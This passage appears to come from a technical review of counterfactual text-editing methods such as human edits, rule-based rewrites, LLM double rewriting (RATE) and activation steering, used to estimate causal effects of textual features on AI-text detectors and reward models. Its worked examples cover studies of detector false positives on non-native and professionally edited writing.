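A counterfactual text changes one feature of an original and keeps the rest, as when an editor splits an article's long sentences but leaves its verbs alone. To study a detector, a researcher has a few hundred texts edited this way. The researcher first chooses a feature, two values for it and a population. For example, the feature could be passives, either kept or removed, and the population could be human-written abstracts that contain them. After someone writes the second version of each abstract, the researcher checks the edits, runs the unchanged detector on both versions and averages the differences in score. The result estimates the average effect of passives on the detector's score for abstracts that contain them.

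Comparing each text with its own rewrite also reduces noise. Suppose the standard deviation of scores across texts is 0.3. Comparing 200 abstracts that have passives with 200 others that don't gives a standard error of 0.03 for the difference in mean score. If the effect of the edit has a standard deviation of 0.1 across abstracts, 200 rewritten pairs give a standard error of 0.007.

### Edits by people, rules and language models

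For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to change one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) and nothing else. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text for every aspect and gave it a star rating.

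The researchers then measured how a star-rating classifier responded to the edits. Changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings. The same change to service raised the predicted rating by 1.42 stars and human ratings by 0.98, so the classifier responded almost one and a half times as strongly as human readers. This difference would be hard to discover from unedited reviews if restaurants with good service also tend to have good food.

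A program can make some edits by rule, for example by replacing ", and" with a full stop and a capital letter wherever both halves are complete sentences. Rules take little compute, and their side effects are predictable. But a rule can only use information already in the text, so it often can't make a passive sentence active, because many passive sentences leave out who acted.

Language models can fill such gaps. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review and hold the confounders fixed. They then compared the effects estimated from these edits with those estimated from human edits. The average error, where 0 means identical effects, was 0.30 when the prompt contained three examples. A much smaller model trained on human edits did slightly better, at 0.28. Searching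 for a suitable existing review instead of writing one gave an error of 0.52 at best, and picking one at random gave 0.66.

Averaging over ten rewrites of each review lowered ChatGPT's error to 0.28 and the smaller model's to 0.24. Averaging would also suit rewrites that replace passives, since a passive can be replaced in more than one way.

### Checking the rewrites

The researcher has to check that a rewrite changed the target feature and little else. In CEBaB, the majority label matched the goal for 99 per cent of the edits. Countable features are easier to check, because the software that measured them in the original can measure them again in the rewrite. The researcher should record the actual change as well as the intended one. If an editor removes three of four passives and the score rises by 0.06, removing all four may raise it more.

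Leaving the rest of the text unchanged is harder. Edit distances in CEBaB, where 0 means identical texts and 1 means completely different ones, cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, so many edits affected most of the review. A detector study could calculate all 80 of Xia and colleagues' features for both versions and list those that changed. Gat and colleagues used a similar check when they generated rewrites to train another method. They used classifiers to predict the other aspects of each review and discarded any rewrite in which an aspect meant to stay fixed had changed.

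Discarding bad rewrites skews the sample, because some texts are harder to edit than others. If most of the failures are long abstracts with many passives, the estimate from the remaining pairs is for short abstracts with few passives.

A single quality score can hide why a rewrite failed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) compares three rewriting strategies on 50 pairs of chatbot answers, using two language models to rate each rewrite from 1 to 10. A low rating can mean that the target feature did not change or that too much else did. Leaving the target unchanged pulls the estimated effect towards zero, while changing too much else can push it in either direction. One of the judges, GPT-5-mini, also writes the rewrites, which is a good reason to have a second judge.

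### Features that cannot change alone

Grammar makes some side effects unavoidable. Changing "the samples were heated by the technicians" to "the technicians heated the samples" shortens the sentence from seven words to five. It removes "were" and "by", two of the function words that many detectors might respond to. It also raises the share of past-tense verbs, which Xia and colleagues calculate by dividing the number of such verbs by the number of words. If "were heated" counts as one verb, the share rises from one in seven to one in five, though the tense is the same.

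The Gunning fog index, which estimates the years of education that a reader needs, cannot change at all unless something else does. Its formula is

fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

Cutting the average sentence from 24 words to 12 lowers the readability index by 4.8, and so does cutting the share of long words from 20 to 8 per cent. A detector's output may change after one edit but not the other, so "the effect of readability" has no single value. It is better to edit sentence length and word length separately and report both effects.

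The same goes for short sentences (ten words or fewer). Splitting a 24-word sentence in half produces no short sentences, while splitting an 18-word sentence produces two. Comparing the two edits would help separate the effect of sentence length from that of the extra full stop.

Reward models, which score chatbot answers to help train language models, have the same problem. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) call exact counterfactual texts intractable and use approximate rewrites instead. They give the example of an answer whose length changes along with its clarity.

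In the passive example, the lost function words are mediators, like the added pronoun "we", so they are part of the effect of avoiding the passive. To study the verb form by itself, the researcher needs a control edit that keeps the passives but removes a similar number of function words elsewhere. *RewardExplainer*'s untargeted comparison edits could serve a similar purpose, because they show how much the score changes when a language model edits something other than the target.

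### Rewriting twice

A language model can also make avoidable changes, such as correcting spelling when asked only to make a text more positive. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed a method that can remove the average effect of such changes even if nobody has identified them. They designed it for reward models, but it applies to any model that gives a text a numerical score.

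Let R(y) be the score of text y, and let W be 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it does not. Re(y, w) is a language model's rewrite of y in which the feature has the value w. The naive estimator involves no rewriting:

naive = average R(y) over texts with W = 1 − average R(y) over texts with W = 0

It is the association between the feature and the score, including any confounding. The other two estimators calculate a difference for each text and average the results:

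| Estimator | Text with the feature | Text without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) |
| Double rewrite | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

The double-rewrite estimator, called RATE, compares the score of the rewrite with the score of a second rewrite that restores the feature's original value. It does not use the original text's score. Averaging the differences over texts that have the feature estimates the feature's effect in those texts, and averaging over all texts estimates the average treatment effect.

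One of the paper's examples is a film review that begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The target feature is whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. GPT-4o's rewrite begins with "Great", and the rewrite of that rewrite begins with "It was great". Neither has typos. The original scores −7.6, and both rewrites score −5.6. The single-rewrite difference is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so the opening vowel appears to lower the score, but the corrected spelling caused the difference. The double-rewrite difference, which compares the two rewrites, is zero.

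### Why the side effects cancel

The proof divides a text's properties into the target W, properties Z that the language model never alters, such as the topic, and properties ξ that it may alter, such as the spelling. It needs two assumptions. One is that the language model replaces ξ with a random draw from the same distribution, whichever way it is changing the feature. The other, additivity, is that the score is a sum of two parts:

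R = a(W, Z) + b(ξ)

For a text with the feature, the double-rewrite difference is then

a(1, Z) − a(0, Z) + b(ξ″) − b(ξ′)

where ξ′ comes from the first rewrite and ξ″ from the second. Since both are draws from the same distribution, the last two terms cancel on average and leave the effect of the feature. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased under these assumptions if the scores are bounded, and that its error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts. They present the assumptions only as sufficient conditions, to show that the method can work at all.

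With a single rewrite, the side effects don't cancel within a pair, but they can cancel between groups. Let p be the share of texts that have the feature. If side effects raise the score by e₁ on average in these texts and by e₀ in the others, the single-rewrite estimate is

true effect + (1 − p) × e₀ − p × e₁

The error is zero when the groups are the same size and need the same amount of correction, but not when only the texts with the feature contain typos.

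The first assumption is strong because it requires that the second rewrite not add to the unintended changes made by the first. Suppose a text with the feature contains eight typos, each of which lowers the score by 0.1, and every rewrite corrects half of the remaining typos. The single-rewrite difference compares a text with eight typos to one with four, so it underestimates the feature's effect by 0.4. The double-rewrite difference compares a text with two typos to one with four, so it overestimates the effect by 0.2.

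A side effect that depends on the direction of the rewrite is a bigger problem. A language model might add examples whenever it lengthens an answer and delete them whenever it shortens one. The effect of length estimated by double rewriting would then include the effect of the examples. Reber and colleagues recommend checking whether the second rewrite restores the original distribution of scores, which it did not do on a set of chatbot dialogues. This check can show that a single rewrite would mislead, but it cannot detect side effects that the second rewrite undoes, which are the ones double rewriting fails to remove.

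### Tests of the three estimators

The typo example comes from an experiment in which the true effect should be close to zero. Reber and colleagues used a program to insert typos only into film reviews that started with a vowel. As they increased the share of misspelt words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

For a second test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose score should depend on whether a review is positive but not on its length. They sampled about 9,000 film reviews in different proportions, varying the correlation between length and sentiment from none to perfect, where every long review was positive and every short one negative. The naive estimate of length's effect grew with the correlation. Both rewriting estimates stayed close to zero, although the single-rewrite estimate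 drifted downwards.

They also tested the helpfulness of an answer, a feature that should affect a reward model. Its true effect should stay the same when the sample changes. The naive estimate rose as they made helpful answers more likely to be complex. The two rewriting estimates changed little, and the double-rewrite estimate changed less.

The researchers then applied the method to several leading reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite ones for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" many developers worry about, in which reward models favour long answers, may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models was a revision of another, meant to reduce several biases, including length bias. By the double-rewrite estimates, the revision reduced length bias less than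 it first appeared to, and it may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

The paper prints the scores for eight randomly chosen answers to questions from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Averaged over these, the estimated effect of length is 0.014 with the naive estimator, 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewrites. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show why the estimates differ. One answer begins "Pros for ssd's: -Smaller form factors available" and scores 0.134. The longer rewrite has tidier formatting and scores 0.174. The second rewrite is shorter but still tidy and scores 0.163, so most of the gain came from something other than length.

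No one knows the true effects for the real reward models, so these results depend on the assumptions and on the prompt. GPT-4o was instructed to make an answer longer "but change *nothing* else", which is impossible to follow literally because extra words add content. The estimate therefore measures the effect of GPT-4o's way of lengthening an answer.

Some texts can't be sensibly rewritten to change one feature. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive and then negative, it produced "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues therefore inspected the rewrites and used only datasets in which the feature was well defined. The method is otherwise cheap, and rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

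### When the rewriter leaves its own style

When a language model rewrites texts to test a reward model, its writing habits interfere with the measurement, but an AI-text detector is supposed to respond to those habits. If GPT-4o removes the passives from a human-written abstract, the result is partly AI-written, so a higher detector score may be a correct response to GPT-4o's wording.

Very small edits can change whether a detector flags a text as AI-written. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had language models polish 300 human texts to different degrees and discarded versions whose meaning had changed too much. GLTR, an early detector, flagged 6.8 per cent of the untouched texts and 40.9 per cent of the texts with "extremely minor" changes by GPT-4o. In one printed example, most of the changes are to commas and capital letters, but GPT-4o also put asterisks around two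 film titles, as chatbots often do. If a model asked to change only the passives in a text also added asterisks, researchers who made just one rewrite of each text could easily attribute the effect of the asterisks to the passives.

The right label for a rewritten text is unclear. *MixDetect* (2026) reports that several recent studies treat AI-edited or mixed text as a third class, alongside human-written and AI-generated text.

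Double rewriting helps because it compares two texts that a language model has edited. Whether the traces of this editing cancel depends on how the detector responds to a second rewrite. Fast-DetectGPT, a faster variant of DetectGPT, flagged 10.1 per cent of texts when a language model had been told to change 1 per cent of the words, and 9.6 per cent when it had been told to change 75 per cent. A second rewrite probably has little further effect on a detector like this.

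Other detectors may respond more gradually. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) reports that two detectors could generally rank human peer reviews by how heavily GPT-4o had edited them. They scored 0.90 and 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but a random ordering of four texts with relevance values of 0 to 3 averages about 0.81 on this kind of measure. If a detector does respond to the amount of editing, it will rate the second rewrite as more AI-written than the first. The resulting errors have opposite signs for texts with and without the feature, so they cancel in the overall average only if the two groups are equally large and equally affected.

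One way around this is to make two separate rewrites of each original, one that removes the passives and one that keeps them but rephrases something else. Both versions have then been edited once. The researcher would still have to check that the language model edits as heavily when it keeps the passives as when it removes them.

### Scores near the ceiling

Even if the traces are equal, they can hide the effect. A detector's network first calculates a number called the logit, which can take any value, and then converts it into a score f between 0 and 1:

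logit = log(f / (1 − f))

Suppose a human abstract with passives has a logit of −1, removing the passives adds 1, and any rewrite by a language model adds 6. A second rewrite adds nothing further. The comparisons come out as follows:

| Comparison | Difference in logit | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Human edit and original | 1 | 0.5 − 0.269 = 0.231 |
| Single rewrite and original | 7 | 0.998 − 0.269 = 0.729 |
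| Single rewrite and double rewrite | 1 | 0.9975 − 0.9933 = 0.004 |

The true effect on the score of the human abstract is 0.231. A single rewrite gives an estimate about three times as large, most of which comes from the language model's style. The double rewrite gives about a fiftieth of the true effect, because both versions score above 0.99 and so can barely differ. If the researcher counted changed verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, the double rewrite would show no effect.

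Additivity fails here because the effect of the passives on the score depends on how AI-like the rest of the text is. It holds for the logits, so the double rewrite gives the correct difference of 1 when measured in logits. Adding this difference to the logit of the untouched abstract and converting back gives the correct score of 0.5. A study that rewrites human texts with a language model should therefore record logits if it can.

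Effects may not be additive even when measured in logits. A real detector might respond to passives only in texts that otherwise look human, so that passives would not change the logit in other texts. Rewriting the same texts with several language models would partly test this. For extremely minor edits, Saha and Feizi found an average flagging rate of 45 per cent with Llama 2 and between 25 and 32 per cent with the newer models, so some models leave stronger traces than others. If the estimated effect of passives on the logit is the same whether the traces are weak or strong, additivity is more plausible. However, a commercial service may return only a label or a rounded percentage, and a logit can't be calculated from a score of 100 per cent.

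Human editors avoid the problem when they edit human-written texts, if they don't use a chatbot. When they edit AI texts, the opposite problem arises, because the result is partly human-written. It makes more sense to have AI texts rewritten by the model that wrote them.

Rule-based edits don't introduce a second author, but they can make a text clumsy, which may affect detectors that use token probabilities. DetectGPT relies on machine text becoming less probable after small rewrites, so almost any edit to an AI text could make it look more human to such a detector, whatever feature the edit targets. A control edit of the same size that leaves the target feature unchanged would show how much of the effect comes from editing itself.

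Rules with control edits are probably the best choice for short sentences. Human editors seem worth the cost for passives, at least for a hundred or so texts that can be used to check a language model's cheaper rewrites.

### Counterfactuals from a specified causal model

Human edits are not the only reasonable standard. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object in *LIBERTy* that editing a finished text does not repeat the process that produced it. If a job applicant had been a woman instead of a man, her education and career might also have been different, and with them much of her personal statement.

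The researchers therefore specify the process themselves, in a structural causal model that has an equation for each concept. One of their three datasets consists of simulated interviews with nurses. The equation for a nurse's department uses gender G (0 for female, 1 for male), race R (coded from 0 to 3) and random noise ε:

department = 0.5G + 0.4R + 0.4 + ε, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3

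The coefficients are not meant as facts about real hospitals. With R = 0 and ε = 0.8, a male nurse gets 1.7, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatric care. To create the counterfactual, the researchers change the nurse's gender but keep the noise, ε, the same. The result is 1.2, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care.

GPT-4o writes an interview from each set of values. Both versions use the same question template and the same invented facts about the nurse, and GPT-4o always chooses the most probable next token, so random sampling adds no differences between them. The counterfactual interview is with a woman who works in intensive care. A human editor told to change only the gender would have left her in the psychiatric department. In Toker and colleagues' dataset, the difference between the two versions measures the total effect of gender, including its effect through the department,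 while the human edit would measure only the direct effect.

Toker and colleagues used about 3,200 such pairs to test methods of explaining classifiers. Having a language model edit the original text, which had worked best on the restaurant reviews, gave an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best method that searched for a similar existing text. The edits matched the reference on which of two changes had the larger effect 49 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the search. The researchers attribute this to language models editing much as people do, so the models do well when human edits are the standard and badly when the standard is a new text from the original process.

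That is a plausible explanation, but the comparison had other differences. Gemini edited texts that GPT-4o had written, so the edited versions mixed the styles of two models. The search looked for matches among texts by GPT-4o and used a network fine-tuned on the same kind of data. The prompt may also have made the edits slightly worse. In a smaller comparison, the error was 0.54 when the prompt told Gemini to hold all other concepts fixed, and 0.57 with the prompt that the researchers chose for their main experiments and describe as the best. This difference is too small to explain the gap of 0.21.

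For AI-text detectors, the method suits questions about prompts and generators. A researcher can change one instruction, hold the rest of the process fixed and measure how the detector's score changes. But the new text may differ from the old one in many features, so the result does not isolate the effect of a single feature, such as passives. Because a language model writes both versions, the method also does not measure false positives on human texts.

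### Steering a language model as it writes

A prompt is an imprecise way to change one stylistic feature. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, instead change the language model's internal activations while it generates text. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates these activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. To steer the text, they increase one feature at every token by an amount proportional to the overall size of the activations.

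For each feature, the researchers generated responses to 300 texts at 25 steering strengths. They did this with three language models and three datasets, producing 607,500 texts in total. They then measured how strongly the feature was present in each output instead of relying on the strength they had set. This mattered because some features increased steadily with the steering, some did not change until a sudden jump, and others hardly responded. Features from the middle layers of the language models generally gave the best combination of steady response and coherent text.

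Steering can also alter other properties, so Feldman and colleagues adjust for them. They represent each text by an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content and style. Adjusting for the whole embedding would destroy overlap, as in Gui and Veitch's example of polite emails, because whether the feature is strong or weak can be predicted almost perfectly from the embedding. Feldman and colleagues therefore predict each number in the embedding from the treatment, subtract the prediction and adjust for what is left.

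They prove that the error of this kind of adjustment is at most 2Lδ, where δ is the largest difference in other properties that remains between treated and untreated texts after the adjustment, and L is the most the expected outcome can change per unit of that difference. In simulations with a true effect of 5, this adjustment gave substantially smaller bias and typical error than adjusting for the full embedding.

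The simulations probably overstate how well the method works. Feldman and colleagues generated the outcomes from the adjusted embeddings, so differences removed by the adjustment could not influence the outcome, as they could in real texts. Suppose that steering also makes texts more formal by one unit on average, and that each unit of formality adds 2 to the outcome. The formality predicted from the treatment is each group's average, so subtracting it makes the two groups look equally formal. A linear analysis would then estimate an effect of 5 + 2 = 7, the same as with no adjustment. The bound allows for this, since δ stays large, but a researcher who looked only at the adjusted embeddings would not notice the problem. The method is therefore safest when steering has little systematic effect on anything except the target.

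Steering has a clear advantage for research on detectors because the same language model writes both versions from scratch. A researcher could steer Llama towards shorter sentences and measure how many more of its reviews a detector misses, without a second model's style affecting the comparison. Studying false positives still requires editing human-written texts, by hand or with rules.

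## What edited texts show about AI-text detectors

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experiment with edited human texts, first compared how seven popular detectors classified essays by two groups of writers. One set was 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and the other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT cannot have written them. On average, the detectors flagged 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, against 5 per cent of the American essays. The detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91.

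### Two rewrites of students' essays

The groups also differed in topic, purpose and probably age, so first language may not explain the gap. Liang and colleagues suspected that the cause was limited vocabulary, which lowers perplexity by making the next word easier for a language model to predict. The 18 essays that every detector flagged did have lower perplexity than the rest. To test this explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT edit the word choices in the TOEFL essays to sound like a native speaker's, and simplify those in the American essays to sound like a non-native speaker's.

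| Essays | ChatGPT's rewrite | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | richer word choice | 61.22% | 11.77% | rose |
| American | simpler word choice | 5.19% | 56.65% | fell |

ChatGPT's rewrites improve on the group comparison because each essay keeps its topic and argument. Age and exam conditions cannot explain a fall of 49 points on the same 91 essays, so something in the wording must have changed the detectors' verdicts. How much of the original gap between the groups comes from wording is less certain, because ChatGPT may have changed the essays' vocabulary by more or less than the groups' vocabularies differed.

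ChatGPT also adds its own style to anything it rewrites. That style should raise a detector's score, yet the detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after the rewrite, which strengthens the finding for those essays. The finding for the American essays is weaker, because the detectors may have flagged the simplified versions for ChatGPT's style rather than their plain vocabulary.

The two results together allow a rough estimate of how much this mattered. Suppose that richer wording lowers the false positive rate by w points, simpler wording raises it by w points, and ChatGPT's style adds c points in both cases. Then

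c − w = −49.45 and c + w = 51.46

which gives w = 50.5 and c = 1.0. On these assumptions, the detectors of 2023 hardly responded to ChatGPT's style. But the essays, the instructions and the starting rates all differed, so the two effects may well not have been equal.

Even if they were, w would include everything else that ChatGPT changed along with the vocabulary. A language model that improves word choice will often correct grammar too. Liang and colleagues made one rewrite of each essay, with no control edit and no second rewrite to restore the original vocabulary, so they could not separate the effect of vocabulary from the effects of the other changes. It is also unclear which model rewrote the essays, because the paper's methods section names ChatGPT 3.5 and its discussion names GPT-4.

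### ChatGPT's edits and later detectors

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) cautions that these error rates may not hold for current detectors, and newer results support this. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran Plagramme, a newer commercial detector, on the same essays. It flagged 23 per cent of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on admissions essays from before ChatGPT's release.

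The explanation, like the error rates, may be out of date. Al Ali and colleagues found almost no correlation between the perplexity of the English essays and Plagramme's scores, so predictable wording probably does not account for the 23 per cent.

Later experiments with ChatGPT as an editor have had the opposite result. In *ChatGPT-polished writing boosts the risk...*, Wang, Jairath and colleagues (2025) took research letters from a dermatology journal, half by authors in China, Korea and Japan and half by American authors. They asked GPT-4o to make each letter more readable and keep its meaning. GPTZero classified 97 to 100 per cent of the originals as human, but flagged 75 to 85 per cent of the polished versions as AI-generated. *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) reports that the authors' language background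 made no difference. Originality.AI gave similar results. Both products were among the seven that Liang and colleagues tested.

The developers may since have trained these detectors to recognise ChatGPT's editing. The letters had also already been peer reviewed and professionally edited, so they may have contained little poor vocabulary to improve, and the polishing may mostly have added ChatGPT's style. The instructions and the ChatGPT version differed as well. In ten letters that GPTZero scored as 100 per cent AI-generated after polishing, the researchers found that the meaning of two or three sentences per letter had changed.

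Current detectors can flag texts after far lighter editing than this. When Saha and Feizi had Llama 2 make "extremely minor" changes to human texts, GPTZero flagged 65 per cent of the edited texts, Pangram 43 per cent and ZeroGPT 32 per cent. With such detectors, rewriting a text to change the feature under study can affect the result more than the feature does.

### Manuscripts before and after professional editing

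Park and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the work of human editors. Their data, from the editing company Wordvice, consist of 135,389 documents by non-native English writers from 2018 to 2025. Each document has two versions, the author's original and a native-speaking editor's revision. About half were academic manuscripts, and another 38 per cent came from the company's service for admissions documents. The editors correct grammar, choose better words and restructure sentences, but have to preserve the author's meaning. Company policy lets them use AI tools to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite text. In the median document, the deleted and added text came to 17.5 per cent of the original's length.

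The researchers ran 13 public detectors on both versions, converted every output to a scale from 0 to 1, and counted any score of 0.5 or higher as a flag. The table shows eight of the detectors.

| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing | Average change in score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 19.2% | 8.5% | −0.108 | −0.31 |
| RADAR | 76.0% | 71.3% | −0.037 | −0.24 |
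| BiScope | 1.7% | 1.2% | −0.019 | −0.45 |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% | +0.001 | +0.24 |
| DiVeye | 1.9% | 0.8% | +0.011 | +0.15 |
| RoBERTa | 93.5% | 95.2% | +0.017 | +0.09 |
| LastDE+ | 20.1% | 25.9% | +0.027 | +0.24 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.9% | 29.5% | +0.032 | +0.18 |

The same edits made some detectors flag more documents and others fewer. After editing, MAGE, a fine-tuned classifier, flagged about 14,500 fewer documents, a drop of 10.7 percentage points. Fast-DetectGPT, which uses token probabilities, flagged about 6,200 more, a rise of 4.6 points. The type of detector alone does not explain the direction, because RoBERTa's scores rose even though it is a fine-tuned classifier like MAGE and RADAR.

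The two texts in each pair have the same topic and authorship, apart from the editor's contribution, so these averages estimate the causal effect of Wordvice's editing on each detector's output for documents like these, without relying on correlations between features. The estimate is most reliable for the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, because some later originals may contain AI-generated text. The effects are also larger in the earlier documents. Editing lowered MAGE's false positive rate by 13.0 percentage points in documents from before ChatGPT and by 3.1 points in later ones.

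However, the published figures for the earlier period are inconsistent. In one table, MAGE's figure falls from 21.9 to 8.9 per cent, a drop of 13.0 points, while in another it falls from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent, a drop of 9.1. Fast-DetectGPT's figure rises by 5.4 points in one and 6.4 in the other, and DiVeye's false positive rate falls in one and rises slightly in the other. The two tables may cover different subsets of the documents, but the paper does not explain the difference. For MAGE, the average of the changes before and after ChatGPT, weighted by the number of documents, is −10.8 points with the first figure and −7.7 with the second. Only the first is consistent with the overall drop of 10.7.

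One of the three authors works for Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in how detectors respond to editing. The claim that its editors did not use AI to rewrite is based on the company's policy, not on an independent check. However, the results do little to promote the company's service, since editing raised the average score of ten of the 13 detectors.

Detector scores shifted more in documents that were edited more heavily. MAGE's average score fell by 0.032 in the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.214 in the most edited fifth. The scores of a detector based on entropy (the uncertainty of a language model's predictions) fell by 0.009 in the least edited fifth and rose by 0.032 in the most edited. Park and colleagues call this a dose–response pattern, but no one controlled how much each document was edited. Editors change a document more when it needs more work, and such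 documents may differ in other ways. Before editing, MAGE flagged 25.3 per cent of the documents with an edit ratio above 20 per cent, compared with 19.2 per cent of all documents. High scores have further to fall, so differences in starting scores could explain part of the pattern. The amount of editing accounts for at most 4.1 per cent of the variation in any detector's score changes.

### Which changes matter in practice

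With so many documents, almost any average change is statistically significant, so Park and colleagues also report Cohen's d, which divides the average change by a standard deviation. They conclude that the changes are practically significant for only seven of the 13 detectors. Seven detectors have a d of at least 0.2 in either direction, the usual minimum for a small effect.

This standard has little to do with whether editing gets an author's manuscript flagged. Log-rank, a detector that uses the average rank of each token in a language model's predictions, is one of the seven, with a d of 0.24. But its average score rose by only 0.001, and it flagged every document before and after editing. Fast-DetectGPT isn't among the seven, even though editing caused a net increase of about 6,200 in its false positives.

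The false positive rates themselves depend heavily on how the researchers converted the outputs. For the detector based on log-likelihood, the formula is

score = σ(2 × (average log probability + 5))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The score exceeds 0.5 whenever the average log probability is above −5, which corresponds to a typical token probability of only 0.7 per cent. Nearly all fluent prose meets that condition, so a false positive rate of 99.7 per cent says more about the conversion than about the detector. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute rates depend on the threshold, but they claim that the changes in those rates do not. That is true of the changes in score only. If a detector already flags almost everything, editing cannot add many false positives, however much it raises the scores.

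Another limitation, which Park and colleagues acknowledge, is the lack of AI-written documents. Without them, the study can't show whether professional editing raises Fast-DetectGPT's scores as much for AI texts as for human texts. If it raises both equally, the detector would separate edited texts as well as before, and a higher threshold would remove the extra false positives. If it raises only the human scores, the detector would separate edited texts less well, and no threshold could fully fix that.

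### Bundled edits

A professional editor who corrects a verb may also replace an adjective and split the sentence. In a subsample of the documents, 66 per cent of the edits were mixed, 16 per cent were to grammar, 14 per cent to vocabulary and 0.1 per cent purely to syntax. Comparing the texts before and after editing therefore measures only the combined effect of these changes. To find out which changes were responsible, Park and colleagues went back to correlations.

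Such correlations can give a feature's effect the wrong sign. Suppose that correcting one error per 100 words raises a detector's score by 0.05, and that replacing one plain word per 100 with a rarer word lowers it by 0.03. Three manuscripts need different amounts of work:

| Errors corrected per 100 words | Plain words replaced per 100 words | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.02 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.04 |
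| 3 | 3 | +0.06 |

The number of replaced words correlates perfectly with the rise in score, even though every replacement lowers the score. To separate the effect of replacing words from that of correcting errors, the analyst would need manuscripts in which editors corrected many errors and replaced few words, or the reverse.

Such opposing effects are realistic. Al Ali and colleagues point out that a limited vocabulary makes a learner's text more predictable to a language model, while grammar errors make it less predictable. Vocabulary seems to matter more in the TOEFL essays, since they are more predictable than the American essays. In Czech, which has more complicated word endings, errors seem to matter more, and learners' essays are less predictable than those of native schoolchildren. This might also explain why ChatGPT's vocabulary edits made the TOEFL essays less predictable, whereas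 Wordvice's editors, who also corrected errors, made the documents they edited slightly more predictable.

Park and colleagues suggest that editing raises the scores of detectors based on token statistics because it makes the text more predictable. This is true by definition for the log-likelihood detector, whose score is calculated from the average log probability of the tokens. This explanation does not identify which changes in the writing made the tokens more probable.

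Changes in score also correlate too weakly with changes in individual features, and too similarly across detectors, to explain why the detectors disagree. An increase in the share of function words (such as "the" and "of") correlates with a rise in score in all three detector families, but only at 0.064 to 0.071, which accounts for about half a per cent of the variation in ranks. A feature with nearly the same association in every family can't explain why the same edits raise one detector's scores and lower another's. The type of edit looks more promising as an explanation for RoBERTa, whose score rose by 0.046 with syntactic edits and fell by 0.004 with grammar edits. But editors chose the type of edit to suit the manuscript, and very few edits were purely syntactic.

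The paper discusses these results under the heading "linguistic drivers", then says that they "do not establish causal effects of any individual linguistic feature". Xia and colleagues acknowledged a similar limitation of their feature shifts. The editing study has an advantage over theirs, though, because the company has records of the individual edits. Researchers could make one version of each original with only the grammar corrections and another with only the vocabulary changes, then run the detectors on both.

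Changing one feature of a text and keeping the rest the same can correct a mistaken conclusion drawn from comparing groups. Al Ali and colleagues trained a detector on Czech text using a relative of RoBERTa. It wrongly flagged 28 per cent of essays by native schoolchildren and 48 per cent of essays by learners as AI-generated, which looks like a bias against learners. The researchers noticed that the schoolchildren's essays contained non-breaking spaces, characters that look like ordinary spaces but prevent a line break. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the false positive rate on the native essays rose to 58 per cent, higher than on the learners' essays. The words had not changed, so the non-breaking spaces had caused the lower rate on the native essays. These characters did not occur in the detector's training data, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to classify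 text with rare tokens in general as human.

### Rewording AI-written blog posts

Editing AI texts shows how many of them a detector will miss afterwards. Madler (2026), in *SlopShape*, collected 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT and had five language models each write a counterpart to every post. Another model then answered multiple-choice questions about how each post presents its content, such as whether the conclusion restates the thesis. Madler trained a classifier on 176 of these structural features, leaving out those about writing style. The classifier reached a macro-F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) of 97.0 per cent on posts from companies outside the training data.

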